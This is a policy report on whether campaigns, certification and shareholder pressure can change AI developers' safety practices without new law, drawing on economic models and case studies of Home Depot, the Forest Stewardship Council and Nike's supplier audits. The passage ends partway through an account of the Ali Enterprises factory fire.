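# Can civil society pressure change AI developers' safety practices without regulation?

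## How outside pressure works on a company, and what AI developers have promised

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of their safety commitments began as voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven American companies gave the Biden White House a list of AI safety commitments. Griffin (2023), writing as Mozilla's head of public policy, objected in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* that without penalties or a watchdog the list amounted to a "handshake agreement". On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and independent audits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. President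 Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. By early December, several of the same companies had also signed ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with UK–US relations, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

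Someone has to hold a company to a promise of this kind. A legislature could, but Duball describes the US Congress as stuck and the president as opposed to a federal law. That leaves campaign groups, employees, customers, investors and auditors. Such groups have sometimes changed what companies do in forestry, clothing, farming and oil where no law required it, but they have often failed. Whether they could change frontier developers' safety practices depends on how such pressure works and what the developers have promised.

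### What a safety framework contains

Developers make their most specific promises in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The main part of a framework is a set of capability thresholds, each tied to a response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of such an "if-then commitment": if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens its security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. Developers commonly test a model before adding safeguards and assess the remaining risk afterwards. Many frameworks also cover how to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.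 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all follow this pattern. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fall short of a stated level.

Anyone who uses these frameworks to put pressure on developers has to deal with gaps in them, which some developers admit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's policy in which the company says it keeps a list of worrying capabilities for which the threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present". Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, so a company can later remove a commitment that campaigners persuaded it to add. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Published company policies*, which shows Anthropic's policy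 moving from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026.

### Campaigns, certificates and shareholder votes

Outsiders mostly use three instruments to influence companies. One is the pressure campaign, in which outsiders or employees organise to make a company grant a specific demand by making refusal more damaging. Activist groups run most of these campaigns, but unions and a company's own staff also run some. Campaigners may boycott a company or disrupt its business, but *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014) observes that activists most often target its reputation. A company with a damaged reputation finds it harder to recruit and to raise capital. Some companies have little public reputation to lose, and *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) describes how campaigners got round this by targeting the companies' supply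 and distribution chains. A market campaign works this way, by targeting a producer's large customers.

A certification scheme is a private standard whose followers are audited and may then display a label or certificate. Campaign groups, industry associations or both set the standard. A company loses nothing by staying out unless buyers ask for the certificate, so schemes depend on market campaigns or on buyers who have their own concerns. Where buyers do ask, certification can spread widely. Abito and colleagues cite an estimate that private certification covers 14 per cent of the world's temperate forests and 7 per cent of its fisheries.

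Investors can press a company by filing a shareholder proposal, a resolution that is put to a vote at the annual meeting and usually does not bind the board. Pension funds, religious investors and campaigners who buy shares for the purpose all file them. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) gives the example of the animal-rights group PETA, which buys stock in McDonald's and Burger King so that it can threaten a resolution if private talks fail. A board can easily refuse a proposal when few investors vote for it. A proposal that BP phase out oil and gas production got 7 per cent of the vote, although it drew a good deal of publicity, according to *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003). A large vote is harder to ignore, since the same investors elect the directors.

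### When a company gives in

David Baron, an economist at Stanford, introduced the term private politics for contests in which an activist tries to change a company's practices without going through lawmakers or courts. The simplest formal version is in Baron and Diermeier (2007), *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward if the company accepts and threatens harm if it refuses. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit under its present practices, π(x_D) for its profit if it meets the demand, r for the reward and h for the harm. The company concedes if

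π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

The condition can be rearranged as π(x₀) − π(x_D) ≤ r + h, where the left side is the profit the company gives up by conceding. Most campaigns threaten and offer little, so as a rough rule, a company gives in when the demand costs it less than the harm it expects from refusing.

Shell's retreat over the Brent Spar fits the rule. In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink this disused 14,500-ton North Sea oil storage platform. Greenpeace activists occupied it with journalists on board. German drivers, who could buy fuel from another brand for much the same price, stayed away from Shell, and sales at its German stations fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The extra cost of dismantling one platform on land was small compared with those losses, and Shell dropped the plan that June.

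The beer company Anheuser-Busch, by contrast, resisted outside pressure. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson demanded that it place 15 per cent of its bank deposits, wholesalerships and purchases with black-owned businesses, and threatened a boycott. The company already had a record of minority hiring and purchasing, and a vice president followed Jackson from city to city presenting that record to the press. Jackson ended the dispute in 1983 without an agreement. The demand was expensive and the boycott threat had little public support. Baron thinks that most boycotts probably fail and that people remember the ones that worked.

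Suppose campaigners demand that an AI developer let outside auditors test every new model for two months before release. In this invented example, the delay and audits would cost the developer $40 million a year, while refusing would cost it $50 million in cancelled subscriptions and harder recruitment. The developer gives in because doing so saves it $10 million.

Add a rival that faces the same demand and the same threat. Suppose that customers want the newest model, so that a developer which holds back alone loses $30 million of business to the other. The developer's losses, in millions of dollars a year, now depend on what the rival does:

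| | Rival gives in | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer gives in | 40 | 70 |
| Developer refuses | 20 | 50 |

If the rival refuses, giving in costs $40 million plus $30 million in lost business, which is more than the $50 million the campaign can inflict. If the rival gives in, refusing costs $50 million but brings in $30 million of the rival's business, so the net loss is $20 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of giving in. Each company does better by refusing whatever the other does, so both refuse and lose $50 million each, when they could have lost $40 million each by giving in. The campaign can still do as much damage as before, but it would now have to threaten each company with more than $70 million, where $50 million used to be enough, or else bind both companies at once.

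Companies sometimes commit to a standard together. When the Rainforest Action Network, a US environmental group, campaigned against Citigroup for financing destructive infrastructure projects, Citigroup joined three other banks in setting up the Equator Principles, a common standard for such loans. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted it, according to Baron and colleagues. Among the companies that sign, a shared standard removes much of the competitive advantage one could gain by refusing to change.

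It is unclear, however, whether that $30 million should be positive or negative. If hospitals and banks prefer a model that outsiders have tested, the developer that concedes first gains business, so competition gives it a reason to concede. Baron and Diermeier also find that when an activist can choose among several companies, each may improve its practices in advance to send the campaign elsewhere, which can produce a race to the top. The effect of competition therefore depends a good deal on whether frontier developers' customers punish delay more than they reward caution.

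Campaigning uses up the activist's resources too. In the worked version of Baron and Diermeier's model, the best demand for change beyond what the company already does falls with the square of what each step costs the company. Doubling that cost cuts the best demand to a quarter, because a given threat wins less change and a large threat is less worth mounting. Threats also take fewer resources against companies that will probably concede, since the activist has to carry out a threat only when the company refuses. Activists therefore look for such companies, and companies have reason to seem unlikely to concede. Conceding once can also be a mistake because, unless the activist can credibly promise to stop, the improved practice becomes the starting point for the next demand.

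Threats from one group can make companies cooperate more with another. Baron, Neale and Rao tested this in an online experiment in which participants played two internet companies, a friendly privacy group that could endorse only one of them, and a hostile group that would attack the other. The more harm the hostile group threatened, the more the companies offered the friendly one. The researchers designed the game to measure behaviour within their own model, so it is weak evidence about how real companies behave, but it suggests why a group that advises AI developers might benefit from another group protesting outside their offices.

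### The threat of a law

A company may also change its practices because it expects a law if it does not, which makes the change only partly voluntary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how this works. People who want a law must first pay to organise and lobby, and an industry can volunteer just enough change to make that not worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the citizens who want it and that getting it would cost them 4, leaving them 6. If the industry volunteers changes worth 7 to them, they are better off not lobbying, and the industry avoids the larger changes the law would have required.

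That result depends on citizens being able to see whether the industry delivers its 7. Lyon (2003), in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, is not very worried about this, because citizens who find the voluntary effort inadequate can still use the resources they have saved to press for a law. Citizens can often measure a shortfall in pollution cuts, but it is much harder for outsiders to see how carefully a company tested an unreleased AI model.

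Maxwell and colleagues show that companies cut toxic emissions when membership of conservation groups rose, and they treat membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. But members of these groups can boycott as well as lobby, so the finding would be the same if companies feared only campaigns. Lyon gives more direct evidence from the chemical industry. After the 1984 gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the US chemical manufacturers' association made its members join a safety programme, Responsible Care, partly to head off government intervention. A former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate".

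Lyon separates industry programmes of this sort, which tend to appear when a strong law looms, from voluntary programmes that governments sponsor, which in the United States tend to appear when a law has no chance of passing. President Clinton's climate programmes, for example, followed the defeat of his energy tax in 1993. The White House accord of 2026 looks more like Clinton's programmes, because the president opposes legislation and Congress is deadlocked. The accord is therefore poor evidence that developers feared a federal law that September. However, Duball also reports that a run of AI security incidents had brought public concern to a peak, which may partly explain the accord.

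"Without regulation" here means only that no new rule compels the particular change. Existing law is nearly always involved. Securities law governs which proposals reach a shareholder vote, and contract law can make a private agreement enforceable. In AI, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that publishes one today is partly obeying the law, unlike one that did so in 2023.

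### Promise, practice and outcome

Pressure can succeed in changing what a company promises, what it then does (its practice), or what happens in the world (the outcome). Greenpeace won a promise from Shell not to sink the Brent Spar, and the practice followed when workers dismantled the platform and used it to build a quay in Norway. The outcome is less clear. Two scientists wrote in *Nature* that sinking it would probably have done minimal harm, and some others thought that disposal on land carried the greater environmental risk. Greenpeace had estimated that 5,000 tons of oil sludge remained on the platform, against Shell's figure of about 100, and later apologised for its estimate.

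Some AI companies that promised to publish safety frameworks have not done so. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts only twelve that had. Carrying out commitments is harder than publishing a framework, and companies do it unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. It is harder still to tell whether the frameworks prevent harm, because they aim at rare disasters, and a year without one would look much the same whether or not the safeguards worked. Abito and colleagues point out that an agreement without legal force needs something to sustain it, such as a credible threat to restart the campaign.

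A company may change its practices for reasons unrelated to the campaign that claims credit. Innes and Sam (2008), writing about voluntary pollution cuts, list several motives that could each produce the same behaviour. A company may want to deter lobbying for stricter rules, to bring on rules that hurt its rivals more, to avoid being sued, or to avoid a boycott. DuPont offered in 1988 to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, when it also held a large lead in substitutes for them. The usual ways to estimate what a company would have done without a campaign are to compare it with similar companies that nobody targeted, to look at what it had planned before the campaign began, and to check whether the change outlasted the pressure. The comparison with untargeted companies can mislead because, in Baron's theory, the threat of a campaign may change more companies than campaigns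 themselves do. If an untargeted company changed to avoid becoming a target, the comparison understates the campaign's effect.

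## Forestry: the Home Depot campaign and the Forest Stewardship Council

Forest certification grew out of governments' failure to agree on a convention to stop tropical deforestation at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The next year, a coalition of environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a nonprofit that sets a standard for managing forests and allows companies that meet it to put a label on their wood. According to *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015), the founders wanted a voluntary, market-based approach to the problem.

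At first few buyers asked for the label. Around the time of Home Depot's promise in 1999, only 1 per cent of the lumber sold worldwide was certified, according to *Home Depot's Old Promises on Old Growth*, an article by Sprawl-Busters, a group that opposes large chain stores. Campaigners therefore pressured the buyers.

### The campaign against Home Depot

The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) wanted Home Depot, the world's largest retailer of old-growth wood, to stop selling it. Old-growth wood comes from forests that have never been logged. Home Depot had promised RAN and other groups a change in 1997, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood* gives the company's failure to deliver as one reason for the protests of October 1998.

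According to Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, a coalition that included Greenpeace and the Sierra Club held five national days of action between 1997 and 1999. Activists led "dead rainforest" tours, took over intercoms and, in August 1998, hung a banner on Home Depot's headquarters in Atlanta. The environmental news service edie quoted the Rainforest Action Network's list of its tactics, which also included a national advertising campaign, work with large shareholders, demonstrations at several hundred stores and opposition to new stores at city council meetings.

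RAN targeted Home Depot rather than logging companies partly because of the retailer's size. In *RAN30*, the group's own history, Herrera puts Home Depot's share of the world lumber market at close to 10 per cent, so a single decision by the company would affect many suppliers.

Giving in also costs a retailer less than it costs a logging company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retailer earns $5 million a year from old-growth wood and would earn $4 million from replacement products. Conceding costs it $1 million. A logging company that earns $5 million by cutting old growth on its own land would lose the full amount, because it has nothing else to sell. Refusing is also riskier for the retailer, because its customers walk past the protesters and can buy from a competitor, whereas a logging company sells to sawmills that most of the public could not name. Under Baron and Diermeier's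 rule, the retailer is therefore much more likely to concede. In AI, a large business customer could play Home Depot's role if it could buy a comparable model from another supplier.

In August 1999 Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, announced at the company's 20th anniversary dinner that it would stop selling wood from "endangered areas" by the end of 2002 and would give preference to certified wood. Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot's Endangered Forest Policy* (2004) reports that a shareholder proposal filed by Trillium and the advocacy group As You Sow had come before the annual meeting three months earlier. A campaigner quoted in San Diego Earth Times treated "endangered areas" as Home Depot's preferred name for old growth, but the terms are not equivalent, because old growth describes a forest's history, whereas someone has to decide which areas are endangered.

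The order of events suggests that the campaign mattered. Home Depot made a promise in 1997 and didn't follow through, then made a firmer one, with a deadline, after more than a year of protests. BuildingGreen's *RAN Launches Campaign Against Use of Lumber in Home Building* credits the group with a pivotal role, although the trade publication also noted how much some environmentalists disliked RAN's tactics. It is much harder to say which tactic influenced the company, because the store protests, council meetings and shareholder proposal overlapped.

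A presentation called *Global Forest & Trade Network* lists Lowe's, 84 Lumber, Wickes and the window maker Andersen among the companies that followed Home Depot in announcing plans to phase out wood from endangered forests. Some of them may have acted to avoid becoming the next target, which makes them a poor comparison group for Home Depot. RAN did seek new targets, turning to home builders, who by its estimate used 72 per cent of the nation's lumber.

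Most judgments of what Home Depot did afterwards come from parties with a stake in the answer. Five years later, Trillium called the promise a major victory. Sustainability Magazine's *How The Home Depot Became a Leader in Sustainable Forestry* credits the company with a system for tracing where its wood comes from. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group that had belonged to the original coalition, sharply criticizes the company in *Home Depot*, describing 23 years of a "hands-off approach" to the policy. The investment firm Green Century later filed a shareholder proposal on deforestation, which the board opposed, according to NRDC's *Home Depot Investors Call for Major Forest Policy Renovation*. Home Depot has since expanded the policy, and Green Century welcomed the change. The company kept a written policy for a quarter of a century but updated it only after new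 pressure, and the 1999 promise had no auditor of its own.

### How FSC certification works

A retailer can refuse to buy wood, but it cannot easily find out how a forest on another continent is managed. The FSC offers to find out for it, starting with a standard of ten principles and 57 criteria that apply in every country. These cover the rights of workers and indigenous peoples, compliance with the law, management plans and the protection of forests of high conservation value, and they forbid owners to convert natural forest to other uses. National groups then write indicators that fit local conditions. The indicators may add to the international criteria but not weaken them.

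The FSC's members govern it through three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, each divided into a northern and a southern half. The chambers have equal voting weight, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else simply by joining in large numbers. The FSC has over 1,200 members in more than 90 countries, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). For the October 2025 General Assembly in Panama, members debated 49 motions, voted on 36 and passed 16.

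The FSC leaves inspections to certification bodies, which are auditing firms accredited for FSC work. A forest owner who wants a certificate hires one of these firms, and its auditors compare the forest with the standard and issue "corrective action requests" that list what the owner must change. A certificate lasts five years, with annual inspections, and an owner who fails to correct a fault promptly can lose it. A separate organisation, Assurance Services International, oversees the certification bodies.

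Forest owners choose and pay their own certification bodies, so an auditor known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Factory certification has the same weakness, and AI certification would too if developers paid for their own audits. Oversight of the auditors reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the company being inspected still pays them.

Certified wood then has to stay identifiable on its way to the shop, so each manufacturer, processor and trader that wants to sell it as certified needs a "chain of custody" certificate showing that the firm can keep track of it. A plank might pass from a certified forest to a sawmill, a furniture factory and a wholesaler. If the sawmill has no certificate, the factory cannot put the FSC label on its tables. This is why there were about forty times as many chain-of-custody certificates as forest certificates in 2025 (68,037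 against 1,678). Firms may also mix certified wood with certain kinds of uncertified wood, which the FSC calls controlled wood, so some labelled products contain timber from forests that have no FSC forest certificate.

A certificate shows that a firm has a tracking system, but a trader can sell more "certified" wood than it bought without being detected automatically. The FSC investigates high-risk supply chains for such false claims and has been trying to keep Russian timber out of the system. In Panama, FSC members voted to evaluate, though not yet to adopt, a digital system that would track volumes for every certificate holder.

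### Rival labels and Greenpeace's departure

Forestry companies could also respond to the campaigners by writing their own standard. The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. In 1999 European forestry associations set up the scheme now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025) describes PEFC as a more flexible alternative to the FSC. National bodies write their own standards, and PEFC endorses those that meet its benchmark, including SFI's.

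An industry label makes it cheaper for a forestry company to satisfy a customer who asks for certified wood. If the customer accepts any certificate, the company can choose the easier one, and campaigners then have to persuade buyers that the labels differ. If buyers care about the difference, the industry scheme has to become stricter to be credible.

Both seem to have happened to some extent. SFI at first relied heavily on its members' own reports and later brought in outside audits. The FSC loosened its labelling rules to admit products that mix certified and uncertified wood, which made the label practical for paper and panel mills with many suppliers. Dröge and colleagues note some convergence between the FSC and PEFC, but still rate the FSC as more stringent because it has tighter rules on auditor independence and a minimum standard that applies everywhere, while PEFC's national standards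 can end up reflecting what the industry already does.

Some environmental groups came to think that the FSC had conceded too much. Greenpeace International (2018), a founding member, announced in March 2018 that it would not renew its membership. ABC News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018) quotes Greenpeace's complaint that the FSC had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction". The FSC denied that it allowed deforestation and said responsible harvesting was its core mandate. A later letter from several groups, published by Earthsight, complained that the timber industry was drowning out the environmental chamber and weakening the standard. The three-chamber design was supposed to prevent this by giving each chamber equal votes, but the chambers can still differ in money, staff and willingness to do committee work.

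In TTJ (2018), a timber trade journal, a Greenpeace spokesman also said that a credible scheme must publish its assessment reports and maps of the forests it certifies, so that outsiders can check them. He called certification "helpful but insufficient" and still advised companies that need virgin fibre to buy products made wholly of FSC-certified material and to do extra checks of their own. Greenpeace offices in countries with stronger governance could remain FSC members, and Greenpeace Canada did, because it saw the FSC as a useful forum for disputes over caribou habitat and indigenous rights. Greenpeace still saw some value in certification but doubted that it works where the state is weak.

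### Where certification spread

At the end of 2025 the FSC had certified 171.4 million hectares, 7.4 per cent more than a year earlier. The total was still below its 2019 level of more than 200 million hectares, mainly because the FSC suspended certificates in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026) reports that PEFC covered about 300 million hectares in 2023. Many forests hold both certificates. Allowing for this overlap, the two schemes covered roughly a tenth of the world's forests in 2019.

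Very little of this area is in the places that worried the FSC's founders. About 85 per cent of certified forest is in Europe and North America, and only 13.5 million hectares of the FSC's total, or 8 per cent, are tropical. The world lost 4.3 million hectares of tropical primary rainforest in 2025, according to the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026). Certification costs more relative to income in poor countries, and forest owners there must improve more to meet the standard. A label on exported timber can also do little to protect forest that farmers clear for cattle or soy, so later campaigners targeted soy traders instead.

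Certification in Mexico depended heavily on outside support. Blackman and colleagues report that forests in the south were certified largely because government agencies subsidised it, and those in the north because owners wanted to sell to Europe. At least 100 forests had obtained certificates since 1996, but only 48 certificates were still active by 2015.

### What certification changed in the forests

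Simple comparisons of certified and uncertified forests overstate the effect of certification. Owners who already manage their forests well can pass an audit cheaply, so they are the most likely to apply, and their forests would look better than others even if certification had changed nothing. In Mexico, the early promoters deliberately sought out such forests. Good studies therefore compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones, track the two groups over time, or combine these methods.

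Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) studied certification in Mexico and could not reject the hypothesis that it had no effect on deforestation. According to their 2015 working paper, they used satellite images to follow 3,010 forest units from 2001 to 2012, 64 of which were certified at some point. They compared each unit with itself in other years and with similar units. The average unit lost 0.11 per cent of its area a year. Clearing was 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points higher in certified years, a difference well within what chance could produce. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about a third. The satellite images also miss damage that thins a forest without clearing it, and certification may be best at reducing that kind of damage.

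Blackman and his coauthors also suggest a simpler explanation, that auditors may have asked for little change on the ground, leaving little for satellites to detect. In an earlier study of more than 1,000 corrective action requests to 35 Mexican forest operations, Blackman and two other colleagues had found that most concerned minor procedural matters.

Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, reached a more favourable result for Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They compared 67 villages that overlapped with four certified logging concessions with similar villages in uncertified ones. For each group, they calculated the difference between the change in forest cover before certification, from 2000 to 2006, and the change afterwards, from 2006 to 2008. The comparison favoured the certified villages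 by about 5 percentage points of forest cover, with a standard error of 2.9, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Reports of air pollution and respiratory illness also fell relative to the other villages, but gaps inside the forest grew by almost 4 square kilometres per village, probably because of selective logging.

The Indonesian result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. It rests on only four concessions and two years of follow-up. The first period in the calculation is three times as long as the second, so villages that had been losing forest faster all along, at a steady rate, would also score higher on this measure.

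Dröge and colleagues summarise similar studies elsewhere, and the results vary widely. In Chile, certification cut the conversion of natural forest to plantations by 13 per cent. Researchers in Peru and Cameroon found reductions of 0.1 and 0.03 per cent, each in only one of the regions they examined. Others found no improvement in Sweden or in Russia's northern forests. A study of the Brazilian Amazon found that certification made deforestation less likely. In its own summary, FSC stresses that the effect can be strong where governance is weak, the opposite of what Greenpeace feared.

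Comparisons of countries have mostly found no evidence that certification reduces forest loss. Dröge and colleagues used satellite data from 2005 to 2019 for up to 122 countries and found that those with more certified forest did not lose less forest, after controlling for income, population, corruption and the size of the farming and forestry sectors. Taylor and colleagues found the same for 2013 to 2023. In contrast, the FSC's annual report highlights a study of 70 countries which concluded that certification maintains or increases forest cover. That study used figures that governments report to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which still count clear-cut land as forest if the owner intends trees to grow back.

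Satellite data have the opposite fault, since they count an ordinary harvest as a loss. Dröge and colleagues also tried a measure of net change over twenty years, which allows for regrowth, and still found no link. But certified forest is such a small part of most countries' forest that a real local benefit could easily go undetected in a national average.

The strongest evidence in the FSC's favour comes from a study of mammals. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) paired seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones nearby. Camera traps at 474 locations took nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. They recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kilograms and 2.5 for forest elephants,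 but there was no difference for animals under 10 kilograms.

One would expect that pattern if certification reduces hunting, because hunters prefer large animals, which breed slowly. Certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other sources of meat and pay for patrols. The researchers also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified forests. They matched the sites closely on distance to roads, rivers and settlements, but they had no photographs from before certification, so they cannot rule out that the certified forests had more wildlife to begin with. One certified company refused them access. They compared logged forests only with other logged forests, and they still put protecting unlogged forest first.

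*FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias et al., 2024) pooled evidence from 57 studies and found more plant species in certified areas, while the effect on mammals varied by species. *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025) reviewed rigorous studies of deforestation in developing countries, but those on certification were too few and too different from one another to pool. After three decades of certification, researchers still have no average estimate of its effect on tropical forest loss.

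Part of the reason is that the schemes have not published the boundaries of all their certified forests, so nobody can compare them all with the satellite record. Dröge and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both had to use national totals instead. To find out whether the label works, researchers need largely the same information that Greenpeace demanded in 2018. In September 2025 the FSC released a tool that lets forest managers add their boundaries to a public map.

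## Apparel: Nike, factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

Like the Rainforest Action Network, labour campaigners in the 1990s targeted a company that the public knew. Nike designs and markets shoes and clothes but leaves nearly all the manufacturing to contractors, which by then were mostly in Asia. In 1992 Jeff Ballinger, an American labour activist who had worked in Indonesia, published a pay slip in *Harper's Magazine*. It belonged to a woman who earned about 14 cents an hour making Nike shoes.

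Nike's managers at first denied responsibility, saying that contractors employed these workers and that Nike's business was marketing and design. The company wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992 but kept its inspection results private.

That position became harder to defend. In 1996 *Life* magazine printed a photograph of a Pakistani boy stitching a Nike football, and students began to press universities over Nike's contracts to supply their sports teams. In November 1997 activists released a leaked report that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had written for Nike after inspecting a shoe factory near Ho Chi Minh City. The inspectors had found that workers in parts of the plant were breathing chemical fumes at up to 177 times Vietnam's legal limit and that 77 per cent of the workforce had respiratory problems, but the public learned this only through the leak.

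In May 1998 Phil Knight, Nike's founder and chief executive, told the National Press Club in Washington that his products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised to raise the minimum age to 18 in shoe factories and 16 in clothing factories, to meet American standards for indoor air and to let outside groups take part in monitoring. He did not promise higher wages, although pay had been the subject of Ballinger's article. Nike's contractors replaced many of their solvents and glues with safer ones, and a researcher who returned to the Vietnamese factory in 1999 found much better air, though some hazards remained.

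Nike's profits roughly halved in the year to May 1998, but it is hard to say how much the protests cost the company. The Asian financial crisis had cut its sales in the region, and American teenagers were buying fewer sneakers. The slump may still have made Nike readier to concede, since it was a bad time to lose more customers.

Students also wanted the names of the factories, so that unions and human rights groups could check conditions for themselves. Clothing companies had long said that competitors would use such lists to poach their suppliers. In 1999 Nike named the factories that made clothes for several universities, and in April 2005 it published the names and addresses of more than 700 factories. Levi Strauss published its list later that year, so the commercial risk was probably smaller than the industry had said.

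Between those two disclosures, Nike had to defend its public statements in court. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued it for false advertising over its claims about factory conditions. Nike argued that the constitution protected the claims as free speech, but California's supreme court disagreed, and the company settled in 2003 for $1.5 million. No law had required Nike to say anything about its factories, but consumer law applied once it did. In 2004, California's voters limited such suits to plaintiffs who had lost money themselves.

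### Wages in Indonesia

The best evidence on what the campaigns did for workers comes from Indonesia. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compares how wage growth changed after the campaigns began at two groups of firms: foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions or industries that activists targeted, and firms that activists left alone. After inflation, wages rose much faster at the targeted firms. Those firms also invested less and earned lower profits, and their smaller plants became more likely to close, but the study found no significant effect on employment.

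An earlier version of the study, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), found that unskilled workers' real wages at targeted plants rose by 50 per cent through the combined effect of the campaigns and a higher minimum wage. The minimum wage had doubled, partly because the US government put pressure on Indonesia. The higher minimum reduced unskilled employment, but the campaigns did not, because surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the jobs lost at plants that closed.

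The result on jobs may depend on the industry's growth at the time. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, attribute the rise in employment to stronger demand for shoes and clothes. The same campaign in a shrinking industry might have led to many job losses. The wage gain may also be partly due to the law, because a supplier afraid of losing Nike's orders has a reason to pay the legal minimum wage even when officials do not enforce it.

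Harrison and Scorse's data for the 2005 article run from 1990 to 1996, ending before Knight's speech. If their estimates are right, suppliers were already raising pay while Nike was still playing down its responsibility for those suppliers. Anyone who judged the campaign in 1996 by what Nike had promised would have underestimated its effect.

### Codes of conduct and paid auditors

By the end of the 1990s, clothing brands that came under criticism usually wrote a code of conduct and had auditors check their suppliers against it. The brand or the factory hires an auditing firm, whose staff typically spend a day or two on site. They read pay records, walk through the workshops, interview some of the workers and list faults for managers to correct. SA8000, a standard that the New York nonprofit Social Accountability International launched in 1997, added a certificate, much as the FSC had done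 for forests.

Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, analysed Nike's audits of over 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Nike graded its suppliers, and nearly 80 per cent of the factories the researchers could follow over time kept the same grade or got a worse one. Auditors may have become better at finding faults over those years, which would hide some real progress. Even so, this is a poor return on the large sums Nike was spending on monitoring by then.

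Locke and colleagues think the trouble came partly from suppliers' own difficulties with scheduling and efficiency, which audits do nothing to fix. Brands can make those difficulties worse. For example, if a brand's compliance staff tell a factory to cut overtime, but its buyers then change a design late and keep the delivery date, the factory can only fill the order by working overtime. Conditions improved considerably where Nike also helped suppliers plan their work and raise quality.

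Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke later tested that idea in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, which covered more than 300 of Nike's clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries. Nike had encouraged them to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that cuts waste and gives workers more responsibility for quality. Breaches of labour standards, mostly on wages and working hours, fell by 15 percentage points at factories that adopted it. Health and safety did not improve, likely because factories get better work from workers they treat well but benefit from a fire door only if there is a fire.

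### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi killed over 250 workers, by the International Accord's count. A few weeks earlier the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard that covers fire safety, after a Pakistani subcontractor inspected it. Workers died behind barred windows and locked exits, and the owners had added a wooden mezzanine floor without permission. A Karachi court convicted two men of arson in 2020. An auditor could not have foreseen the arson but could have seen the bars on the windows.

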